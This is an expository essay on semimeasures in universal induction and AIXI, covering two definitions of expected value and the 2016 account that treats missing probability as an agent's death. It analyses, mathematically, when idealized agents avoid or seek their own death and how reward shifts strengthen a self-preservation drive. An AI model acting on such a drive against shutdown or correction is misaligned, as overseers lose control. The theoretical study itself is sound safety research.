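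Normalization also may not remove every slow error. Hutter notes that the unnormalized probability of a wrong bit at step t is at least about 2^(−K(t)), so prediction is relatively poor at steps whose number t has a short description. The easiest proof uses the missing probability, but he conjectures that a similar bound holds for the normalized predictor.

### The case for keeping the missing probability

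The philosopher Douglas Campbell gives the most direct defence of the unnormalized predictor in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (2013). He imagines a black box of unknown origin that stamps 0s and 1s onto a tape. After any string, the box may stamp a 0, stamp a 1, or never stamp anything again. A "two-way" method gives probabilities only to the first two outcomes, and Campbell thinks that Solomonoff needed normalization only because he wanted such a method. A "three-way" method also predicts the third outcome, and it treats the missing probability as the probability that the output has ended.

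Campbell's main argument is that the unnormalized predictor dominates more of the possible sources. A universal machine can simulate any other machine, including one that sometimes stops, so the unnormalized predictor gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any computable semimeasure gives it. The same is true of the probability that the output ends after that string. The normalized predictor dominates all computable proper measures, but it can't do the same for sources that may stop, because it assigns zero probability to an ending. Campbell concludes that the three-way method is less risky.

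Campbell adds that real sources stop. The universe is headed for heat death or a Big Crunch, so nobody can be certain that a process will produce symbols forever. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Chris Wallace, in which a process prints data about every stable isotope in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208. A good predictor should be able to predict that end. Campbell also finds it arbitrary to treat every program as a hypothesis about the source but ignore what a program implies when it stops. His technical complaints about normalization include that there are several rival methods and that the normalized probabilities of strings aren't lower semicomputable.

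The 2011 theorem weakens the argument from risk, though it is consistent with Campbell's guarantee, which covers only computable sources. Campbell compares the predictors by the computable sources they dominate, and the unnormalized one does better by that measure. But when a sequence has an incomputable part, the normalized predictor still learns every computable pattern in it, while the unnormalized one might not. The unnormalized predictor can fail because of the property that Campbell values. It keeps a fixed fraction of the probability that any machine gives to an ending, including the endings that the doubled blocks produce.

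He also cites an objection by the logician Robert Solovay that every way of normalizing changes the relative probabilities along some sequence by an unbounded factor. Solomonoff normalization does this on the 2011 sequence. Because the loss keeps returning to at least δ, normalization raises the probability of the string so far by a factor that grows without bound. This would be a large distortion if the original probabilities were right, but on this sequence they are wrong, and the growing factor is how the normalized predictor learns the pattern. The complaint about computability matters less for prediction, since the next-bit probabilities are limit computable with or without normalization.

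Sterkenburg raises two further difficulties for Campbell's approach. One is that it isn't clear what it means for a predictor to converge to a semimeasure, because a source that stops provides no infinite sequence to converge on. The other is that sequence prediction is general because any problem can be encoded in the sequence, so the end could be encoded there too.

In Campbell's example, the rest of the tape stays blank if the box stops, so a normalized predictor can represent endings by treating the blank as a third symbol, much like ⊥. A computable semimeasure over bits then becomes a computable proper measure over bits and blanks. The normalized universal predictor for three symbols dominates this measure, and it can predict that the isotope data will end after lead-208 by using the blank, which is part of the data. The three-symbol mixture is still missing some probability before normalization,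 but that missing probability isn't needed to represent the end of the output. Campbell is right that a predictor should allow for endings, but this doesn't require a semimeasure.

### Programs that may never finish

*Beyond Almost-Sure Termination* (Icard, 2017) defends semimeasures for a different purpose. Some cognitive scientists model thinking as running probabilistic programs, and much of the theory allows only programs that halt with probability 1. Icard argues that this restriction is arbitrary.

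Icard's example is a mental simulation of a race. A tortoise starts five units ahead and moves one unit per step. At each step, a hare has a 1 in 4 chance of leaping forward a random distance between one and seven units, so it also averages one unit per step. The program returns the time when the hare catches up. It halts with probability 1, but when he ran it, about one run in 10,000 was still going after ten million steps. If the tortoise moves very slightly faster, the hare may never catch up, and the program has some probability of never halting. Anyone who has to cut off long runs will see almost no difference between the two versions. A mind that builds such programs from experience couldn't easily allow the first version and exclude the second, because checking that a program halts with probability 1 is even harder than the ordinary halting problem.

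There is also a theoretical argument based on Icard's proof that probabilistic programs produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures over finished outputs. The better-known match between computable probability measures and programs that halt with probability 1 is a special case.

These semimeasures differ from Solomonoff's because a program that halts in Icard's setting has delivered its answer, so only endless runs lose probability. In Solomonoff's setting, runs that halt lose probability too. Icard's argument therefore supports allowing programs that may never finish, which universal induction has to do anyway, but it doesn't show whether to rescale the probabilities afterwards.

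The race does show that missing probability can stand for a real possibility. In the version with the faster tortoise, the program runs forever exactly when the hare never catches up. Rescaling the outputs would give the probabilities of when the hare catches up, assuming it ever does. But a programming error that sent the simulation into an endless loop just as often would produce the same semimeasure, and rescaling would then be a sensible repair.

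### Unallocated probability

One can treat a program that stops as a predictor that has run out of predictions. The universal mixture is then a practical way to combine many predictors, none of which has to be true. Wyeth and Hutter write that, on this view, the mixture could perform better if it redistributed the lost probability.

This explains why normalization helps on the 2011 sequence. No program in the mixture correctly describes the whole sequence, because its odd bits are incomputable. Some programs have fitted every bit so far but make no prediction for the next one. If their weight is unallocated, it makes sense to reassign it to the programs that do make a prediction. When a repeated bit is due, nearly all of those programs, by weight, predict it correctly. If the weight is instead a forecast that the sequence is about to end, normalization discards that forecast, and there is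 no obvious reason why that should improve the others.

Someone who reads the missing probability as a forecast of an ending could reply that the 2011 theorem is a one-sided test. It covers only infinite sequences, so a predictor is never penalized for ruling out an ending. In the earlier example with three programs, the source might be program B, which prints 00 and stops. After 00, the unnormalized predictor gives that ending a probability of 1/3, and the normalized one gives it zero. But this reply only shows that a forecast of an ending is sometimes right. On the 2011 sequence, the supposed forecast is wrong infinitely often and never improves. If a program that stops printing is instead read as making no further prediction, there is no forecast to be wrong.

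## Two definitions of AIXI's value and what they do when percepts end early

Unlike a predictor, an agent that maximizes expected reward has to judge how good or bad it would be for a sequence to end, because it weights rewards by the probabilities of histories, and some of the probability belongs to histories that break off. For AIXI, the problem first appeared as a discrepancy between two formulas for expected reward that are equal when no probability is missing.

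### Two ways to add up expected reward

The agent follows a fixed policy, so the percepts so far determine each action. Let ν(e₁…eₖ) be the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁…eₖ under this policy, and let rₖ be the reward in percept eₖ. The discount factor γₖ ≥ 0 weights the reward at step k, and the horizon m is the last step the agent considers.

The *iterative value* goes through all complete histories of m percepts and weights each history's total reward by its probability:

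V_it = Σ ν(e₁…eₘ) · (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ), summed over all e₁…eₘ.

The *recursive value* takes the rewards one at a time and weights each by the probability of reaching it:

V_rec = Σ ν(e₁…eₖ) · γₖrₖ, summed over all steps k from 1 to m and all e₁…eₖ.

It gets its name from an equivalent step-by-step rule. The value of a history is the sum, over all possible next percepts, of the percept's probability times its discounted reward plus the value of the longer history. After step m the value is 0. For an infinite horizon, m grows without limit, and the discount factors need a finite sum. (The published definitions also divide by the sum of the remaining discount factors, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.)

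The two values are equal if ν is a proper measure. In that case, summing ν(e₁…eₘ) over the later percepts eₖ₊₁…eₘ gives ν(e₁…eₖ), so the terms of the iterative sum that contain rₖ reduce to ν(e₁…eₖ) · γₖrₖ, as in the recursive sum.

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter starts from the recursive rule for an agent that knows the true environment μ, a proper measure. He unfolds it into the iterative formula and then replaces μ with the universal mixture ξ. He acknowledges the "subtlety" that ξ is only a semimeasure, but says the important point is that its conditional probabilities never exceed 1. The unfolding also requires them to add up to 1, so with ξ the iterative formula is no longer equivalent to the recursive rule. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later exposition of the theory, derives AIXI in the same way.

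The iterative form was a natural choice because, as Leike and Hutter explain, it adapts minimax search, the standard method for games like chess, to environments that involve chance. A chess program can look a fixed number of moves ahead and evaluate the positions it reaches. This works for an agent too, provided that every history reaches the horizon.

### Rewards that disappear

Under a semimeasure, the probabilities of the later percepts may add up to less than ν(e₁…eₖ). The difference is the probability that the stream gets as far as eₖ and ends before step m. The iterative value therefore counts the reward rₖ only where the percepts continue all the way to the horizon. Adding up these differences for all the rewards gives

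V_rec − V_it = Σ L(e₁…eₙ) · (γ₁r₁ + … + γₙrₙ),

summed over all histories with fewer than m percepts, where L is the semimeasure loss when the agent follows the policy. In other words, the recursive value counts an ended history at the rewards it contained, and the iterative value counts it at zero.

In an example with two steps and no discounting, a cautious policy earns 0.4 at each step, with no probability missing. A bold policy earns 1 at the first step, after which the stream ends with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a second reward of 0.

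| Policy | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 1 · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.8 |
| Bold | 1 + ½ · 0 = 1 | ½ · (1 + 0) = 0.5 |

An agent that maximizes the recursive value follows the bold policy, while one that maximizes the iterative value follows the cautious policy. Yet the bold policy is certain to earn a reward of 1 before the percepts can end, which is more than the cautious policy earns in total.

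An agent that maximizes iterative value can make arbitrarily bad choices. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a small reward ε and then zeros forever. The first action has an iterative value of 0 because every history that begins with it ends. The agent therefore takes the second action, however small ε is.

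Leike and Hutter describe the iterative value as conditioning on surviving forever. This is only loosely true, because ordinary conditioning divides by the probability of survival and the iterative value does not. Dividing the bold policy's 0.5 by its 1/2 chance of a second percept gives 1, which makes the bold policy the better choice again. An agent that conditioned on survival would ignore the risk of an ending. Without the division, the agent acts as if an ending would erase all the reward it had received.

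They also compare the iterative value to the measure mixture, the version of Solomonoff's prior that leaves out programs that stop. In the measure mixture, the division only rescales every string's probability by the same constant. But an agent's probability of survival depends on its policy, so the division can change which policy is best.

The iterative value can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at the first step whatever it does. At the second step it can take a certain reward of 0.1, or gamble on a percept that gives a reward of 0.5 but arrives only with probability ½. At the start, the iterative value is 1.1 for the safe option and ½ · 1.5 = 0.75 for the gamble. After the first step, only future rewards count, so the values are 0.1 and 0.25. The agent therefore plans to take the safe option but then gambles. Under the recursive value,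 the gamble is better by 0.15 at both times.

### A constant chance of ending

The problem gets worse with a longer horizon. Suppose the stream ends with probability p > 0 at every step, and the total discounted reward is at most B. The probability of reaching step m is (1 − p)ᵐ, so the iterative value is at most B(1 − p)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows. With a 1% chance of ending at each step, only about one history in 23,000 reaches step 1,000. If every percept gives a reward of 1 and γₖ = 2⁻ᵏ, then with an infinite horizon the recursive value is about 0.98 and the iterative value is 0.

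Discounting may make a reward at step 1,000 negligible, but if percepts end at that step, the iterative value still loses all the rewards before it. If percepts have a constant chance of ending at each step under every policy, then every policy has an iterative value of 0, and the agent is indifferent between earning 1 at every step and earning nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 2 half the time and otherwise ends the stream. With γₖ = 2⁻ᵏ, always taking the first action has a recursive value of 1, and always taking the second has 2/3. The iterative values are 1 and 0, so the first policy is better under both definitions. If we change the order so that the 2 arrives before each risk of an ending, the second policy's recursive value rises to 4/3 but its iterative value is still 0, so the two definitions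 rank the policies differently.

AIXI's mixture always includes environments that never end, so its iterative value doesn't have to be zero. But the value under a mixture is a weighted sum of the values under its components, and a component with a constant chance of ending adds nothing to the sum, however much weight it has. Suppose an agent gives 99% of its weight to an environment where the left button gives a reward of 1 and each step has a 1% chance of being the last. The other 1% goes to an environment that never ends and where only the right button gives a reward. With an infinite horizon, the agent presses the right button, because the likely environment has zero iterative value under every policy.

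### What the choice does to computability

Leike and Hutter had a more technical reason to prefer the recursive value. They wanted an ideal agent, like an ideal predictor, to be at least limit computable. One obstacle is ties between actions, because establishing that two actions are exactly equally good is harder than finding out which is better. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting an ε-optimal policy, whose value is always within ε of the best possible. The other obstacle is the iterative value with an infinite horizon.

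For the recursive value, they proved that AIXI has an ε-optimal policy that is limit computable. For the iterative value, they proved that for some universal mixtures and some ε, no ε-optimal policy is limit computable, though one becomes so with an oracle for the halting problem. Requiring exact optimality raises their upper bound by one level of the arithmetical hierarchy in both cases. With a fixed finite lifetime, their upper bounds are the same for both definitions.

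The difference comes from how the two sums behave as the horizon grows. If rewards are never negative, the recursive sum never falls as steps are added, so an algorithm can approximate it from below. The same is true of the probability of the history so far, so dividing the sum by that probability gives a limit-computable value. The iterative sum can fall at any later step because more histories may end. Confirming that its limit is above some number therefore takes infinitely many checks, as it does for the measure mixture.

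The proof of the negative result makes the agent's choice depend on an endless series of computations. At a certain point, the agent chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever. The other gives a reward of 1 at each step as long as the next computation in the series halts, and if one never halts, the percepts stop. Under the iterative value, the second action is better only if every computation halts. In the mixture used in the proof, the better action's value is higher by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of optimal has to choose it and thereby decide whether every computation halts, which is harder than the ordinary halting problem. Under the recursive value, an agent that needs only approximate values can ignore computations that come late enough, because discounting makes the rewards that depend on them negligible.

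The choice of definition doesn't affect AIμ when the true environment is a proper measure, because the two values are then equal. If the discount factors are also computable, ε-optimal AIμ is computable, because it can ignore everything beyond a certain step.

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call the recursive value "arguably the correct one" and restate their earlier results in terms of it. (They also swap the symbols. V is the iterative value in their 2015 paper and the recursive value in this one.)

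### The worth of an ended history

Leike and Hutter speak informally of an environment "ending", but say their formal argument doesn't rely on this interpretation. They decline to discuss whether it is reasonable to give an ending positive probability, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, calls this a philosophical debate. Computability gave them a reason to choose the recursive value without entering that debate.

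The choice of definition can still change which policy is optimal. If a history that ends after the first reward in the two-step example has total value u, the bold policy is worth ½ · u + ½ · 1, which exceeds the cautious policy's 0.8 exactly when u is above 0.6. The bold policy is therefore better under the recursive value, which sets u to 1, but worse under the iterative value, which sets u to 0. The semimeasure does not determine u, and other values are possible. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let the designer assign a utility to every finite and infinite history, subject to a continuity condition that guarantees an optimal policy exists.

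The recursive value also assigns zero value to everything after the percepts end, as if the agent had entered a state where every reward is zero. Martin and colleagues use this value function in their account of death. The same values can also be interpreted without assuming that percepts ever end. Wyeth and Hutter show that when rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the recursive value is also the expected reward if the missing probability always goes to the worst continuation.

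Adding up what has arrived so far may be the wrong rule for an agent with a different goal. An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose results are hard to predict, to learn about its environment. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely environments. One action produces a percept only 10% of the time, but that percept reveals which environment the agent is in. The other produces a percept half the time, but it is always the same percept and reveals nothing. Without normalization, the first action has an entropy of about 0.43 bits and the second 0.5, so the agent chooses the uninformative action. Solomonoff normalization changes the figures to 1 bit and 0, and Leike and Hutter define this agent with normalized probabilities.

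The same authors keep the missing probability for an agent that seeks reward and redistribute it for one that seeks information. In both cases, defining the value function requires an assumption about what a history is worth when its percepts stop.

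## The 2016 proposal that missing probability is the chance of death

Martin and colleagues interpret the end of an agent's percepts as its death, and the conditional loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it dies now. They also show that subtracting the same amount from every reward can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

### Death as the end of percepts

In this theory, a policy assigns actions only to histories that end in a percept, so an agent that receives no percept after an action never acts again. Martin and colleagues call this *semimeasure-death*. An agent dies at step t if the environment μ returns no percept after the history h and the action a. The probability of dying at that step is the conditional loss of μ after h and a. They intend this definition to match the ordinary idea of death, after which one perceives and does nothing. In *Death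 & Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for their conference talk, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give two reasons for defining death from the agent's point of view. An objective definition is difficult even for living organisms, and they wanted to understand how an agent would reason about its own death.

The definition refers only to percepts, so it doesn't distinguish the agent's destruction from the end of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the same reading and counts both as death. It also allows the policy to be a semimeasure, so an agent can die by failing to produce an action. In the 2016 paper, the policy always produces an action, and only the environment can end the interaction.

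Martin and colleagues also point out how general the definition is, since some semimeasure can represent any pattern of death probabilities. Let d(ha) be any rule for the probability of death after history h and action a, and let q be any proper measure over percepts. The environment

μ(e | ha) = (1 − d(ha)) · q(e | ha)

then has a conditional loss of exactly d(ha) everywhere. There are infinitely many such environments for the same d, because q can be anything. If d and q are computable, μ is computable too and belongs to AIXI's mixture.

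### Death as a trap

Another natural way to represent death in reinforcement learning is as a state that the agent can never leave. General environments have histories instead of states, so Martin and colleagues define this *death-state* through a death percept. An agent is in the death-state if the environment is certain to return the death percept at every step from then on, whatever the agent does. The observation in this percept has no effect on behaviour, because no action can change anything, but the reward in it, the *death reward*, determines how much the agent gains or loses by entering the state.

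This definition covers more than death. An agent locked in an empty room, with the same view and reward forever, is in a death-state. So is an agent that receives the highest possible reward forever. Both still receive percepts and choose actions, which an agent can't do after semimeasure-death.

An environment can also have a death-state and missing probability at once, so there seem to be two ways to die in it. To deal with this, Martin and colleagues turn each environment μ into a proper measure μ′ by these rules:

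- The death percept is new, meaning that μ never produces it, and its reward is 0.
- As long as the death percept has not occurred, μ′ gives each ordinary percept the same probability as μ does.
- The death percept receives the missing probability.
- Once the death percept has occurred, it recurs at every later step with probability 1.

The death percept must be new because of the last rule. If it were one of μ's ordinary percepts, the agent could receive it while alive, and the rule would trap the agent in a state that μ does not contain.

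For example, suppose an agent can press one of two buttons at each step. The left button always returns a reward of 0.4. The right button returns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent never receives another percept. In μ′, the right button returns the death percept with the remaining probability of 0.1, and that percept then repeats forever. The probabilities after each button now add up to 1.

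### Why a reward-maximizing agent acts the same in both

Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same recursive value in μ and in μ′, after every history of ordinary percepts. Each series of percepts contributes its probability times its discounted last reward to this value. In μ′, the series fall into three groups:

1. A series with no death percept has the same probability in μ′ as in μ, so it contributes the same amount to the value.
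2. A series that ends in a death percept contributes nothing, because its last reward is 0.
3. A series in which an ordinary percept follows a death percept has probability 0.

Only the first group contributes, and its total is the value in μ. Since this holds for every policy, the same policies are optimal in both environments. (Strictly, a policy for μ′ also needs actions for histories that contain the death percept, but those actions have no effect.)

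In the example with two buttons, let γₖ = 2⁻ᵏ, so that the discount factors add up to 1. An agent that always presses the left button has a value of 0.4 in both environments. If it always presses the right button, the reward at step k arrives with probability 0.9ᵏ, which gives a value of

Σ 2⁻ᵏ · 0.9ᵏ = 9/11 ≈ 0.82.

In μ′ the agent also receives death percepts, but these add only zeros. The right button is therefore better in both environments.

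A different death reward would break the equivalence. Let D be the discounted time the agent spends dead, which is the sum over all steps k of γₖ times the probability that no ordinary percept arrives at step k. A death reward of r then adds r · D to the policy's value. Always pressing the right button gives D = 2/11, so a death reward of −3 lowers that policy's value to 9/11 − 6/11 ≈ 0.27, and the left button becomes the better choice.

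The theorem applies to every chronological semimeasure, including the universal mixture that AIXI uses. AIXI therefore acts exactly like an agent that assigns the missing probability to a permanent state with zero reward. Martin and colleagues infer that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. Such an agent can act as if death had a value of 0, but its designer might have wanted a different value.

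### When an agent that knows its environment avoids or seeks death

The two theorems about behaviour concern AIμ, which knows the true environment μ, rather than an agent that has to learn it. This separates the effect of the rewards from any mistakes in the agent's beliefs. Both theorems use the lemma that an action with a conditional loss of 1 has value 0, because every percept after it has probability 0.

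Martin and colleagues prove that when rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ doesn't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. They assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. Since no reward is negative, that value must be positive, so the action is better than death, which has a value of zero.

Without this assumption, the agent may be indifferent between living and dying, since both have the same value if every future reward is 0 whatever it does. Martin and colleagues leave such cases out because they involve no interesting decision. The cases aren't unusual, though, because an agent with a fixed lifetime gives no weight to rewards after its last step and so has no reason to stay alive from then on.

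If rewards are bounded and all negative, AIμ takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one is available. Such an action has a value of 0. Any other action has some chance of producing another percept with a negative reward, so its value is below 0, provided the next step has a positive discount factor.

Martin and colleagues also summarize this result as applying to rewards between −1 and 0, which is slightly too broad because the proof requires every reward to be strictly below 0. If an agent can stay alive with a reward of 0 at every step, living has a value of 0, the same as death.

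Neither theorem covers risky actions or a death that comes later. With non-negative rewards, AIμ still presses the right button in the example, accepting a 10% risk of death at every step to earn 1 instead of 0.4. The abstract's phrase "dogmatically self-preserving" therefore overstates the theorem. An agent with negative rewards may accept a worse reward now to die later. Suppose it can receive −0.5 at every step forever, or receive −0.9 once and then die. With γₖ = 2⁻ᵏ, the values are −0.5 and −0.45, so it chooses to die.

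### Why shifting the rewards changes the choice

When the environment is a proper measure, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which policies are optimal. This rule makes the theory's usual assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 look harmless. Leike and Hutter noted in 2015 that the rule requires the environment to be a measure, and the 2016 paper shows what can happen when it isn't.

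Suppose an agent can either live forever with a reward of 0.5 at every step or take an action that ends its percepts immediately. With γₖ = 2⁻ᵏ, living has a value of 0.5 and death has a value of 0. The following table shows how changes to the rewards affect the agent's choice.

| Change to the rewards | Value of living | Value of death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | Live |
| Multiply every reward by 10 | 5 | 0 | Live |
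| Subtract 1 from every reward | −0.5 | 0 | Die |
| Subtract 1 from every reward and from the death reward | −0.5 | −1 | Live |

Multiplying the rewards by ten leaves the agent's choice the same because the death reward of 0 stays 0. Subtracting from the rewards changes the choice because the subtraction applies only to percepts the agent receives, and the agent receives none after death. To restore the original choice, a designer would have to lower the death reward by the same amount. That is possible only in the environment μ′, because μ has no death percept.

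We can also calculate the effect for policies that only risk death. Let T be a policy's expected discounted lifetime, the sum over all steps k of γₖ times the probability that a percept arrives at step k. If we multiply every reward by c and then add b, the policy's value changes from V to

c · V + b · T.

In a proper measure, percepts always arrive, so T is the same for every policy and adding b to every reward doesn't change how the policies rank. In a semimeasure, T can depend on the policy. Adding b then gives the agent an extra b for each step it survives, which penalizes survival if b is negative.

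The choice can therefore change even if every reward stays positive. In the two-button example, T is 1 for the left button and 9/11 for the right. Adding 3 to every reward raises the value of always pressing the left button to 3.4 and of always pressing the right button to about 3.27, so the agent switches from the risky right button to the safe left one. The switch happens when exactly 2.3 is added. Lowering the death reward to −2.3 would have the same effect as adding 2.3 to all the other rewards.

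Martin and colleagues write that the reward range in a sense sets the strength of a universal agent's drive for self-preservation. The formula supports this, because as b grows, the agent cares more and more about its discounted lifetime and less about the original rewards.

This effect also occurs without semimeasures, in ordinary reinforcement learning, when a task can end at different times. An agent in a maze that receives −1 for every step will hurry to the exit, while one that receives +1 for every step may never leave. In μ′, we can produce the same change of behaviour by subtracting 1 from every reward except the death reward. This makes death more attractive relative to living, so we should expect the agent's behaviour to change. With a semimeasure the change is easier to miss, because the death reward, which stays fixed, doesn't appear anywhere in the environment.

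Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it is competent enough, before it can improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

### How much the equivalence shows

The equivalence holds for the recursive value, which counts reward after an ending as zero, but not for the iterative value. In the earlier two-step example, the bold policy's iterative value in μ is only 0.5, because the history that ends adds nothing to it, while the cautious policy's is 0.8. In μ′ that history continues with a death percept, so its reward of 1 is included and the bold policy's value is 1. An agent that maximizes iterative value is therefore cautious in μ and bold in μ′.

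No fixed death reward would fix this, because the iterative value leaves out all the reward an agent earned before it died. The reward for the death percept would have to cancel a different amount after each history.

There are good reasons to prefer the recursive value, but they don't show that missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter say that value function is intended to mean that the interaction ends and the agent keeps the rewards received so far. The theorem states a consequence of this choice, which is that stopping the sum is the same as adding zeros to it forever.

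Martin and colleagues argue that the equivalence of two seemingly different formalisms should make us more confident that both capture something general or fundamental about the death of agents. They write that if the two had predicted different behaviour, one might worry that the results came from the choice of model.

The two formalisms agree because μ′ is constructed to make them agree, so their agreement is not good evidence for the proposal. The construction gives the death percept a probability equal to the conditional loss and a reward of 0. With any other death reward, an agent could choose differently in the two environments. By contrast, mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several very different definitions of computability, and the discovery that these covered the same functions helped persuade people that they had captured the intuitive idea.

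The proof also doesn't depend on the new percept representing death. It would work the same way if we called the percept "connection lost" or "no prediction available" and kept its reward at 0. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer death over another explanation of why the percepts are missing.

The agreement does show, more narrowly, that avoiding or seeking death is not peculiar to probabilities that don't add up to 1. The theorem shows that AIμ behaves the same way in an ordinary probability model with a trap whose reward is 0. Martin and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to real systems, calling their account a preliminary sketch and noting that computable agents may behave differently.

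Semimeasures are general enough that one of them has the right death probabilities, but this doesn't mean that AIXI's mixture has them. The corresponding proper measures μ′ can represent all the same patterns, so this generality isn't unique to semimeasures.

For AIμ, the conditional loss is by definition the true probability that no percept arrives, because μ is the true environment. For AIXI, the loss depends on which environments in the mixture stop and how much weight they have. Wyeth and Hutter call the death interpretation the "mainstream" view, but they know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death.

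Part of AIXI's loss does not depend on danger. AIXI's mixture, like the universal predictor, contains truncated copies of itself that stop after n steps. After n percepts, the conditional loss is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), whatever has happened so far and whether AIXI next sits still or jumps off a cliff.

This minimum is usually small, and the rest of the loss could still vary with danger. For instance, if AIXI has seen many machines stop working after a fall, it might give more weight to environments in which its own percepts stop after it falls. But whether it does depends on how the mixture relates those observations to the end of its own percepts, which neither the equivalence theorem nor the results about AIμ cover.

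## What the agent comes to believe about its own death

AIXI does not know the true environment μ, so its conditional loss is an estimate that changes as percepts arrive. Martin and colleagues prove several theorems about this estimate. They call an environment *safe* if it is a proper measure, so its percepts never stop, and *risky* otherwise.

If the true environment is safe and computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. Its predictions for the next percept converge to the true probabilities. These add up to 1, so the missing part of AIXI's predictions has to disappear. (Partly incomputable sequences, on which the loss may never fade, fall outside the theorem.)

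### Survival as evidence of safety

In a risky environment μ, the estimate falls too. Let μ_norm be the normalized version of μ, which predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the percept. If μ has a conditional loss of d at some step, it gives every percept (1 − d) times the probability that μ_norm gives it. Surviving the step therefore multiplies the odds of μ against μ_norm by 1 − d, so the odds fall whenever d is positive and never rise.

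This requires μ_norm to be in AIXI's mixture. Martin and colleagues call the assumption "not very restrictive", and it holds if μ is computable. It fails for some other members of the class, such as the universal mixture itself, whose normalized version is not lower semicomputable.

Suppose μ has a 10% chance of death at every step, and an agent starts with equal weights on μ and μ_norm. After t steps, the odds of μ against μ_norm are 0.9ᵗ to 1. The agent's estimated chance of death is 10% of the weight it gives to μ.

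| Steps survived | Chance of surviving this long in μ | Weight of μ | Estimated chance of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If μ is the true environment, the chance of death is still 10% after 20 steps. Suppose the agent now faces one last risk of this kind and can avoid it by giving up 5% of its future reward. AIμ gives up the 5%, because it would lose 10% on average by taking the risk. The agent with the mixture expects to lose only 1.1%, so it takes the risk.

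Martin and colleagues attribute this to an observation selection effect, since AIXI only ever experiences histories in which it stays alive. The inference is still correct given the prior. If 1,000 agents start in each environment, about 122 survive 20 steps in the risky one and all 1,000 do in the safe one. About 12 of these 1,122 survivors, or 1.1%, die at the next step. The agent's estimate is therefore right on average over the two environments, though too low in the risky one and too high in the safe one.

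### What "with probability 1" means in a risky environment

The last theorem of the 2016 paper states that if μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero with μ-probability 1, even if μ is risky. The proof adds up the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of μ_norm, weighting each history by its probability under μ. No history is more probable under μ than under μ_norm, so this total is at most what it would be if μ_norm were the true environment. Solomonoff's convergence theorem shows that the total is finite in that case. AIXI's predictions therefore converge to those of μ_norm, which add up to 1.

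(A footnote limits the theorem to AIXI's usual prior. This seems unnecessary, since the argument works for any mixture that gives μ_norm a positive weight.)

The phrase "with μ-probability 1" is hard to interpret here, because an estimate can only have a limit on an infinite history. With a 10% chance of death at every step, the infinite histories together have probability 0 in the measure P over finite and infinite histories. So the probability that the estimate goes to zero is also 0, unless we count every finite history as satisfying the theorem by default. More than half of the agents in this environment die within seven steps, and those that die at the seventh have an estimate of about 3.5% just before they die.

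If the risk shrinks fast enough, an agent can survive forever with positive probability. For example, if the chance of death at step k is 1/(k + 1)², the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the probability of surviving all of them is 1/2. The meaning of the theorem is then clear. Among the agents that live forever, the estimate goes to zero with probability 1. But the true risk goes to zero as well, so the estimate is right in the limit.

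This holds in general. According to *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014), leaving out everything that ends, as the measure mixture does, gives the largest measure that is nowhere greater than the semimeasure. For μ, this measure is μ_norm with each infinite history reweighted by the product of (1 − d) over its steps. That product is positive only if the risks along the history have a finite sum, which requires them to go to zero. So if living forever has positive probability, the true risk goes to zero on almost every history in which the agent lives forever. The theorem therefore never describes an agent that, with positive probability, lives forever and stays wrong in the limit, although Martin and colleagues say that the estimate goes to zero regardless of the true probability of death. The table does show overconfident agents, but they have survived for only a finite time.

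One might instead ask what happens on a "typical" infinite history. For a proper measure, the standard definition of typical is Martin-Löf randomness, which requires a sequence to pass every effective statistical test. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl et al., 2013) looks for a similar definition for semimeasures. A natural candidate is the set of infinite outputs that a machine produces from random input. The paper shows that two machines with the same lower semicomputable semimeasure can differ in this set, so the semimeasure alone doesn't determine what is typical. A computable semimeasure does determine the set, but under a constant risk of death the set is empty, because every random input eventually contains a fatal draw.

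Even for proper measures, convergence with probability 1 doesn't guarantee convergence on every Martin-Löf random sequence. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) constructs a universal semimeasure and a random sequence on which its predictions fail to converge.

### A bound on the total loss

When the true environment is a proper measure μ, we can also bound how much loss there is in total. Let w be the weight of μ in the mixture ξ, so that ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every string x. (The same argument works for an agent, with the probabilities of percepts given its actions.) The relative entropy of μ and ξ over the first n symbols is the expected logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

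Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w), summed over all x of length n.

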